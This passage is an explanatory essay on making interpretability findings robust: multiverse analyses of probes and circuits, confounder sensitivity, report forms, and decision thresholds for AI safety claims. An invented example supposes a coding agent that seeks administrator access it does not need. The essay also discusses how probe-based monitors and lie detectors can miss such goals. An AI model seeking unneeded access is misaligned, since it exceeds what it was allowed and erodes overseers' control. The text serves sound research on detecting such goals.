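| Specification curve | Which choices go with high AUROCs, and could the whole set of results be chance? |
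| Model class reliance | How much could an equally accurate probe depend on this neuron? |

### Which encoder is best?

In *How to Probe Sentence Embeddings in Low-Resource Languages*, Eger, Daxenberger and Gurevych (2020) compared seven encoders, which turn a sentence into a list of numbers, on nine probing tasks in English. They used four types of classifier and six sizes of training set, from 2,000 to 100,000 sentences. These choices don't affect what the encoders contain, so ideally all 24 combinations would rank the encoders in the same order.

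The encoders' scores depended on which of the four classifiers was used. Scores from logistic regression and a small neural network had an average correlation of 0.79. But scores from Naive Bayes, a simple classifier that treats the coordinates as independent, had average correlations of only 0.20 to 0.32 with those from the other three.

For each task, Eger and colleagues found the ranking with the most support across the 24 combinations, then scored each combination by how closely its ranking matched. Logistic regression with 10,000 sentences scored highest, at 7.6 out of 9. The least stable sizes were 2,000 and 100,000, although 100,000 was the default in a popular toolkit.

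Eger and colleagues warn against mistaking this "region of stability" for a "region of truth". Their measure of stability for training-set size also favours sizes in the middle of the tested range, because these have similar sizes on both sides. If they had tested sizes up to a million, the most stable size would probably have been larger. When they applied the stable settings to Turkish, Russian and Georgian, the results correlated only weakly with those for English, though the encoders may really capture different information in each language.

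### Do circuits survive a change of settings?

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) reports a much larger multiverse analysis, which examines circuit discovery instead of probing. A circuit is a subset of a network's internal connections that supposedly explains one of its behaviours. Mahale studied how GPT-2 small, which has 32,491 such connections, completes sentences like "Kristi gave it to" with the right name.

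The grid varied seven choices: the method for scoring connections, the method for disabling them, the altered prompts used for comparison, the metric, the threshold for accepting a circuit, the prompt format and the random seed. Every option came from a published implementation, and Mahale registered the analysis plan before the main run. One of the seven scoring methods crashed every time, which left 15,840 specifications.

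A fixed rule turned each circuit into a statement of the kind a company might file with a regulator. The main version said whether the circuit lay mostly in early, middle or late layers and whether it was small, medium or large, so there were nine possible statements. Mahale then calculated the flip rate, the chance that two specifications picked at random give different statements:

F = 1 − Σ n_c(n_c − 1) / [N(N − 1)]

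N is the number of specifications, and n_c is the number that give statement c. If six out of ten specifications give one statement and four give another, 6 × 5 + 4 × 3 = 42 of the 90 ordered pairs agree. The other 48 disagree, so F is 48/90, or 0.53. With nine equally common statements, F would be about 0.89.

The flip rate was 73.2%. The most common conclusion was a large circuit in early layers (41.1% of the specifications), followed by a small circuit in late layers (28.5%). Mahale describes these as contradictory, but a small late circuit could be part of a large one that lies mostly in early layers. About 60% of the specifications selected either the smallest circuit size (10 connections) or the largest (10,000), so many of the disagreements are between circuits of very different sizes.

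Mahale therefore removed size from the statement and compared only circuits of the same size. The flip rate fell to 27.1% on average. It was zero for circuits with 5,000 or more connections and between 34% and 58% for each smaller size.

These figures cover only the 7,561 specifications that produced a statement. In the other 52.3%, no circuit met the threshold. The threshold excluded only 0.3% of the specifications that used comprehensiveness, which measures how much of the behaviour disappears without the circuit, but 77.9% of those that used sufficiency, which measures how well the circuit works alone. Comprehensiveness therefore accounts for 52% of the statements instead of the planned 25%, and a different acceptance rule could have given a different flip rate. If "no circuit" counts as a tenth outcome, the flip rate over all 15,840 specifications is about 67%.

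Fixing circuit size also changes the comparison with random circuits. Among circuits of the same size, discovered circuits were more consistent than random ones, with a flip rate of 27.5% against 42.3%, so they contain some information. When the comparison included circuits of different sizes, the discovered circuits seemed less consistent than a random set with matching sizes, with a flip rate of 73.2% against 67.7%. But random circuits with 1,000 or more connections all give the same statement, because each one touches every part of the network. A statement can therefore be stable because the method could hardly have produced any other.

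The most important analysis choice depends on which result the researcher cares about. Standardising the metric reduced the original flip rate more than standardising any other choice, but only to 59.4%. However, the metric accounted for only 0.7% of the variance in circuit size (on a logarithmic scale), while 78.8% came from the combination of how Mahale disabled connections and which altered prompts Mahale used for comparison.

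Different specifications select different circuits, but this might not matter if the circuits do the same thing. Mahale tested this by checking whether the circuits got the same examples right, and they agreed hardly more often than chance would predict. This is weak evidence that they work differently, because the smallest circuits were only about 51% accurate, roughly the same as guessing between two names, and may not perform the task at all.

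The experiment covers one model and one task, and Mahale had planned but not yet run a repeat on Pythia-160m. The numbers can't be carried over to probes for beliefs or goals, but the method can be used on them. Mahale also proposes a rule for how much agreement a filed statement should have.

### How strong would a hidden confounder have to be?

A multiverse analysis includes only the alternatives that somebody thought of, and all of them may share a flaw. For example, a probe that tracks formality instead of lying may do well at every layer and with every regularization penalty. *Making sense of sensitivity* (Cinelli and Hazlett, 2020) gives a way to calculate how strong an unmeasured confounder would have to be to explain a result away.

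To apply it to a probe, a researcher could use regression to predict the probe's score from the label and from measured features such as length. Let t be the label's coefficient divided by its standard error, let df be the degrees of freedom (roughly the number of examples), and let f² = t²/df. Suppose an unmeasured feature explains a share a of the variance in the label that the measured features leave over. Suppose it also explains a share b of the variance in the score that the label and the measured features leave over. The feature could reduce the coefficient to zero if

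ab/(1 − a) ≥ f²

The robustness value is the share at which this happens when a and b are equal:

RV = ½(√(f⁴ + 4f²) − f²)

A probe has an AUROC of about 0.90 if its scores are Gaussian in each of two equally common classes, with means 1.8 standard deviations apart. With no other features in the regression, f² is 0.81 and the robustness value is 0.58, so an unmeasured feature would have to explain 58% of the remaining variance in both the label and the score to remove the association between them. More test examples would not change the robustness value, because it depends on f² = t²/df, and t² grows in proportion to df.

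The features of a probing dataset can easily explain the required 58% of the variance in its labels. If the scores of the word-counting classifier in Noël's reanalysis (AUROC 0.993) were Gaussian too, they would explain about 75% of the variance in the label. With a = 0.75, the feature would need to explain only 27% of the remaining variance in the probe score. In the study by Sahoo and colleagues, each type of reasoning came from its own dataset, so a was 1 and no probe score could have ruled out the dataset as the explanation.

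Since nobody has measured the confounder, researchers usually judge how strong it could plausibly be by comparing it with features they have measured. In *Reevaluating Causal Estimation Methods with Data from a Product Release* (2026), a confounder would have needed to explain only 1.31% of the remaining variation in both the treatment and the outcome. One observed feature was stronger than that, so an equally strong hidden one was plausible. However, its effects on the treatment and the outcome were not closely aligned, so a hidden feature like it would have caused much less bias than the worst case. For a lie probe, length and formality would be natural features to compare. The comparison can't show that no stronger feature exists. It also makes sense only for features that could mislead the probe, not for those the model itself bases a belief on, such as the format of a test question.

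### Do all the specifications belong together?

Del Giudice and Gangestad argue that many multiverses combine analyses that are not equivalent. Some options measure the property less accurately or precisely than others, and some estimate a different effect. They recommend treating options as interchangeable only if there is good reason to think they are, and running separate multiverses when this is uncertain.

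Random seeds for fitting a probe are clearly interchangeable, but probe classes are not, at least for some claims. Whether a linear probe can read the colour of a disc in Othello is a different question from whether any probe can, so the answers "no" and "yes" don't conflict. Switching between the two definitions of a lie in role-play also changes the question.

Averaging over unsuitable specifications can hide a real effect. Suppose a model represents a property at only one of ten token positions, and a probe has an AUROC of 0.95 there and 0.50 at the other nine. The average is 0.545, which is barely above chance.

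Political scientists have argued over this problem. Ganslmeier and Vlandas ran 3.6 billion specifications and concluded that findings in the field were fragile. Auspurg replied that many of the specifications were unjustified, and that the estimates became more stable without them. Ganslmeier and Vlandas answered, according to Linde, Sun and Chan, that their method lets researchers see which assumptions matter most. That is a good reason to run many specifications, but not to judge a whole field by how many of them agree.

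Counting specifications can mislead even when all of them are reasonable. Saraceno and Calcagnì (2026), in *Towards a Geometric Characterization of Multiverse Analysis*, do not treat the frequencies of results as probabilities, and require all specifications to estimate the same or comparable quantities. The most common statement's 41.1% share in Mahale's study is not the probability that the statement is true, because the share would change if Mahale added more options that tend to select large circuits.

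Gelman helped introduce multiverse analysis, but in *What's a multiverse good for anyway?*, Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman advise against taking it too seriously as a way to settle a question. They think it works better as criticism. To show that a published result could easily have been different, a critic can fairly include any analysis the researchers might plausibly have run, even if it answers a slightly different question. By this standard, Mahale was right to include circuits of different sizes, because the aim was to find out whether two competent analysts would file the same statement. Including circuits that performed no better than guessing is harder to defend, since a competent analyst would probably check for that before filing.

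Another response is to run fewer specifications and justify each one. Linde, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Making Uncertainty Visible*, recommend registering a small set of important combinations in advance and reporting all of them, including any that fail to run. They acknowledge that choosing the set gives researchers another way to influence the result. Rohrer and colleagues describe a case in which the choice of specifications mattered. Orben and Przybylski used specification curves to argue that digital technology has little association with teenagers' well-being. Twenge and colleagues disagreed with some of the choices, ran their own curves on the same datasets, and found that social media use had a substantial negative association with girls' well-being. The teams continued to disagree, but because both had listed their specifications, readers could see that they differed partly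 over which teenagers and which technology to study.

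## How should a finding about a belief or goal be reported?

Researchers who use probes could list all their specifications, as the two teams studying teenagers did. Several proposals already exist for what should accompany such a list.

The broadest proposal comes from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*. Researchers would first state which behaviour they want to explain, on which inputs, and what kinds of explanation they will consider, such as linear probes. They would then report the residual risk, which is the error left by the best explanation of that kind. A high residual risk, like that of linear probes for the colour of Othello discs, suggests the researchers allowed the wrong kind of explanation. If several explanations fit equally well, the researchers would report them all instead of picking one. They would also give the uncertainty across seeds, datasets and analysis choices,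 compare the result with null models, and state whether the claim is descriptive, predictive, causal or mechanistic. The proposal covers nearly everything a reader would want to know, but it sets no limit on how much analyses can disagree.

Noël recommends three narrower practices: reporting the score for every wording of the prompts, stating the details of the pipeline, and comparing the score with those of directions that have no relevant content under the same procedure, in standard deviations of these null scores. The pipeline details matter because a choice such as the prompt format can change how far a score is above the null. For the smallest Qwen2.5 model, Manek's published score for evaluation awareness was 0.211. Directions built from shuffled labels averaged 0.148 with one prompt format and 0.206 with another, which puts the published score 2.1 standard deviations above the null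 with the first format and 0.2 with the second. Manek's released code contains both formats, with no record of which one produced the published score.

Mahale adds a pass mark. The researcher lists the specifications that a competent analyst could defend, with a citation for every option, and uses published code to turn each result into a statement. The finding passes at tolerance α if the most common statement comes from at least 1 − α of the specifications. Mahale's circuits failed even at a tolerance of 20%, because the most common statement came from only 41.1% of the specifications.

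A regulator could apply this rule without deciding which analysis is right, which is an advantage. But 80% agreement is a fairly weak requirement, since two specifications picked at random would disagree about a third of the time. Vague statements also pass more easily. For a simpler statement with only two possible values, the top share was 72.9%. Large random circuits, which all produce the same statement, would pass at any tolerance. So a pass means little unless a null analysed in the same way fails.

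Readers may also start from different beliefs. Kruschke (2021), in *Bayesian Analysis Reporting Guidelines*, recommends that researchers justify their prior, repeat the analysis with other priors, and give the smallest prior probability that would make the evidence decisive. If the evidence favours a claim by 10 to 1, a reader must start out at least 65.5% sure of the claim to end up 95% sure. In a review of 99 Bayesian articles that Kruschke cites, 87.9% had no analysis of sensitivity to the prior. The guidelines assume that researchers honestly report all their relevant analyses, and Kruschke acknowledges that the guidelines are not designed to prevent selective reporting.

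### Choosing the words

Researchers can follow all of this advice and still overstate a result. For *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026), Joshi, Mueller and colleagues had a language model, with human oversight, compare 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers with the methods behind them. About 53% of the claims could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. That figure is uncertain, because seven language models given the same written instructions produced estimates from 34% to 66%. Joshi and colleagues also warn against citing it as evidence that the findings themselves are unreliable.

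The vocabulary is not settled either. In one paper's instructions for classifying claims, "the model encodes X" is among the strongest kinds of claim, but in its checklist for authors, "X encodes Y" needs only evidence of a correlation. It is safer to say whether a property is decodable, represented or used, and to define those words.

### A report form, with an invented example

The form in this section is a synthesis of these proposals, not a published standard, and the study that fills it in is invented.

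A company wants to know whether its coding agent has the goal of gaining administrator access it does not need. The company uses three sets of prompts. In the first, the system prompt for the positive cases tells the agent to gain access. In the second, a memo among the agent's files gives that instruction instead. In the third, nobody tells the agent to gain access, but access would make the task easier, and the label records whether the agent later tries to get it.

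The researchers try four classes of probe with four penalties each on three sets, which makes 48 specifications. They test each probe on 200 cases, half of them positive, and repeat the analysis on 99 randomly initialised copies of the network. A specification beats its null if the probe classifies more cases correctly on the trained network than on any of the copies. If training made no difference, about one specification in 100 would beat its null by chance. The table shows how many of the four penalties beat the null.

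| Probe class | System prompt | Memo | No instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Two-layer, 10 hidden units | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Two-layer, 256 hidden units | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Small transformer | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| **Total** | **16 of 16** | **16 of 16** | **9 of 16** |

Of the 48 specifications, 41 beat their null, and the seven that failed are all in the third set. The completed form might look like this.

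| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Exact claim and its strength | Decodable: probes can tell from activations at layer 20 whether a prompt contains an instruction to gain administrator access. The study does not show that the agent represents or uses such a goal. |
| Alternatives, and why each is reasonable | Four probe classes, because the form of the representation is unknown. Four penalties, covering the range in published studies. Three prompt sets, because a goal could come from a user, a document or the task itself. No other layer tried. |
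| Results for all of them | 16 of 16, 16 of 16 and 9 of 16 beat their null. All 48 scores attached. |
| Margin over the null | Best linear probe against the best random copy: 90% and 70% (system prompt), 86% and 68% (memo), 54% and 57% (no instruction). |
| Bounds over priors | Probability that the linear probe reads a goal and not just an instruction: 0.06 to 0.50, for priors from 0.2 to 0.8. |
| Tipping point | A reader needs a prior above 0.8 to think it more likely than not that the probe reads a goal. |
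| What would overturn the claim | Probes fail on a new wording of the instruction, or also respond when a prompt forbids the agent to seek access. |

The bounds depend on the researchers' judgement that the linear probe is four times as likely to fail on the third prompt set if it reads only instructions as if it reads a goal. The first two sets do not help to decide between these explanations, because both predict success there. The failure on the third set divides the odds that the probe reads a goal by four, so a reader who started at a probability of 0.8, or odds of 4 to 1, ends at even odds. With a factor of two, the range would be 0.11 to 0.67, so the company should publish the factor along with the range.

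The last item has a precedent outside interpretability. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risks from AI, requires developers to state what evidence could have significantly changed their conclusion. For full credit, they must also say whether they registered this in advance, publicly or with a credible third party.

### Why "85% robust" misleads

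The results show that probes can detect an instruction to gain administrator access in both places where the researchers put one. Without an instruction, linear probes do no better than on untrained networks. More flexible probes can predict what the agent will do, but they may be computing how useful the access would be from the task description. These results don't support a claim by the company that its agent has a goal of gaining administrator access, or that the finding is 85% robust because 41/48 is 0.85.

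The percentage doesn't show the pattern in the failures, and it depends on how many specifications of each kind the company ran. If the company had left out the third prompt set, the share would have been 100%. If it had instead added ten more wordings of the system prompt and all of them had worked, the share would have been 201 out of 208, or 97%. Nobody would have learned more in either case about an agent that seeks access without being told to, which is presumably what the company is worried about.

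A significance test on the 48 results in the invented study would not help, because the results are not independent. The 16 specifications for each prompt set share the same prompts, so the 48 results are closer to three observations than to 48. *Theta beta ratio in attention deficit hyperactivity disorder using a multiverse analysis* used binomial tests to check whether the share of significant results in parts of its 576-analysis multiverse exceeded 5%, but binomial tests assume independence, and analyses of the same data tend to succeed or fail together. Mahale calculates no p-values across specifications for this reason.

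A count of passes also leaves out the size of the differences. *How Robust are Robustness Checks?* (Prallon, 2026) proposes a "robustness radius" for economics, which measures how far the quantities estimated by the checks differ from the one in the main analysis. In the invented study, reporting that the linear probe's accuracy falls from 90% to 54% when the instruction is missing is much more informative than reporting seven failures.

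### Who should choose the alternatives?

A company or critic that writes its own list of alternatives can trim or pad it. Adding a fifth class of probe, too weak to detect anything, would add 12 failures to the invented study and lower the share of successes to 68%. Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021) point out in *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse* that a few unjustified options can make most combinations unjustified. If an analysis involves five choices with two options each, and only one option is justified each time, only one of the 32 combinations, about 3%, is fully justified.

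Registering the list before seeing the results prevents some of this. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for documenting AI evaluations, covers whether the developer preregistered the scope, the intended claims, the level of access to the model and the criteria for excluding tasks. Mahale went further and drafted two abstracts beforehand, so that neither outcome could be written up as a surprise. Mahale also logged every departure from the plan and whether each decision came before or after the result it affected. But registration only settles the list in advance, and Del Giudice and Gangestad note that a registered analysis can still be unrepresentative.

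It therefore helps to record the options the researchers rejected. Short, Inceler and colleagues (2025) describe software for this in *The Systematic Multiverse Analysis Registration Tool for defining multiverse analyses*. Researchers use it to list every option they can find before judging any, and can then give a reason for each exclusion. If an option is missing from the final set, a reader can see whether the researchers rejected it or never thought of it. The software also counts how often each option appears in the final set, which would show if the set included ten near-copies of one system prompt.

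Short and colleagues add a step that removes poor analyses without looking at the result of interest. Researchers set a standard in advance, such as a maximum measurement error, and test every analysis against it on a small part of the data. For probes, the standard could be a minimum accuracy on an unrelated property that the network certainly represents. A probe class that fails this test is probably too weak to include, regardless of its results on goals.

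A deliberately varied set of wordings could exaggerate how much wording matters. Noël responds to this objection by pointing out that the correlations in both published studies fall inside the range that the 36 wordings produced. This is a weak defence, because that range includes nearly every possible correlation. Mahale requires a citation for each option, which is a better safeguard, though it favours established methods over better new ones. It can also allow methods that don't work, such as the scoring method that crashed every time in Mahale's own study.

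The best check on a list of analysis choices is to have other people make the choices. *Heterogeneity in effect size estimates* describes a study with many independent analysts as a multiverse in which each choice counts as often as analysts make it. This avoids padding or trimming the list, because nobody designs it. Studies of this kind have found a lot of variation in other fields. According to *The replication crisis has led to positive structural, procedural, and community changes*, 70 teams analysed one brain-imaging dataset and no two prepared the data in the same way. In *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, at least five analysts independently reanalysed one claim from each of 100 published studies, and only 34% of the reanalyses matched the original result within a set tolerance.

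Analysts who all receive the same activations can vary the probe and the penalty, but not the prompts, and the choice of prompts mattered most in the invented study. A developer should therefore also ask outsiders to write prompts, preferably people who doubt the finding. Kruschke similarly recommends choosing alternative priors that address "the concerns of a reasonable sceptic". In the invented study, a sceptic would surely have asked what happens when nobody tells the agent to seek access.

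None of this guarantees a good study. In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) call for shared guidelines that include null baselines and interventions to follow up on probes, but they warn that a study that passes a checklist can seem more rigorous than it is. They want researchers to keep revising the guidelines as they learn which practices work.

### What does it cost, and when is less enough?

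The amount of computing is usually manageable. In the invented study, 100 networks (the real one and 99 random copies) process three sets of prompts, and the researchers fit 4,800 probes. At ten seconds each, the fits would take about 13 hours on one machine. Adding penalties or probe classes increases only the fitting time, because the researchers can reuse the saved activations, but each new prompt set has to be run through all 100 networks. Noël's main experiment, with ten models and 36 wordings, took about six hours on one consumer graphics card.

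The number of analyses grows quickly if researchers try to vary everything. Kruschke describes a Bayesian model with only six parameters but 27 constants in its prior. Trying two values of each constant in every combination would take about 134 million analyses. Researchers with limited resources should vary the choices that a sceptic would question and test fewer versions of the rest. The company in the example could have tested two penalties instead of four and used the resources saved to add another set of prompts without an instruction. Interventions and newly trained models take far more resources than probes, so it makes sense to save them for claims that survive the tests with probes.

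*The Dead Salmons* exempts exploratory work from the workflow because such work is meant to generate hypotheses, not test them. Researchers should still label the work as exploratory and report how many layers and wordings they tried, or readers may mistake the best result for a typical one.

Developers who judge a monitor only on performance do not need evidence about what the model represents, so they can leave out the interventions and the bounds on whether the probe reads a goal. Joshi and colleagues praise Kramár and colleagues' study of probes in production for reporting how well the probes work without making claims about mechanisms. But *The Dead Salmons* points out that a benchmark of usefulness can also mislead if it has no null and no estimate of uncertainty. A monitor also needs separate results for each situation where it will run. If the company's monitor used a linear probe,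 it would miss agents that seek access on their own initiative, which is a serious gap however anyone interprets the probe.

### Which mistake would be worse?

A developer that wrongly reports a harmful goal may delay or retrain a sound model, while one that wrongly reports the absence of a harmful goal may release a dangerous model. Kruschke advises researchers to keep the probability of a claim separate from the decision based on it, and to explain any costs they assign to errors. If p is the probability that the model has a harmful goal, holding it back for more tests is worthwhile when

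p > (cost of a false alarm) / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for holding the model back is 1%. Suppose that reviewers with different priors end up with probabilities from 2% to 30%. Even the lowest is above 1%, so they should all agree to hold the model back. If a miss is only nine times as bad, the threshold is 10% and the reviewers will disagree.

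To report that a model has a harmful goal, the developer should therefore show that the lowest probability in the range is high, so that even readers who doubted the claim have reason to accept it. To report that the model has no such goal, the developer should show that the highest probability is below the threshold. If the range is 2% to 30% and the threshold is 1%, the developer can report neither. Likewise, a developer who claims the goal is present should show that the claim holds under the analyses least favourable to it, and one who claims it is absent should account for any analysis that seemed to find it. If only one of 48 analyses finds the goal, the result could easily be chance, but that analysis is worth repeating on new prompts.

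Failing to find a goal is weak evidence that it is absent if the test was small. The linear probe in the example got 54% of 200 cases right without an instruction, which gives a 95% interval of about 47% to 61%. In the method Kruschke describes, researchers decide beforehand how small an effect counts as none. If the company had counted accuracies from 45% to 55% as no effect, the result would be undecided, because the interval extends past 55%. With 2,000 cases and an accuracy of 50%, the interval would be about 48% to 52%, which is within that range, and the company could report that this probe found no useful signal.

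To claim more than that, the company would have to show that its method finds such goals when they exist. It could train the goal into 30 copies of the agent and count how many the probe detects. Even if the probe detected all 30, its true miss rate could be as high as 9.5% at 95% confidence. Goals that arise by accident may also be harder to detect than planted ones. Cooney, Africa and Irving found a similar gap in the lie detectors they tested, which did worse on beliefs that came from training than on lies the models were prompted to tell.
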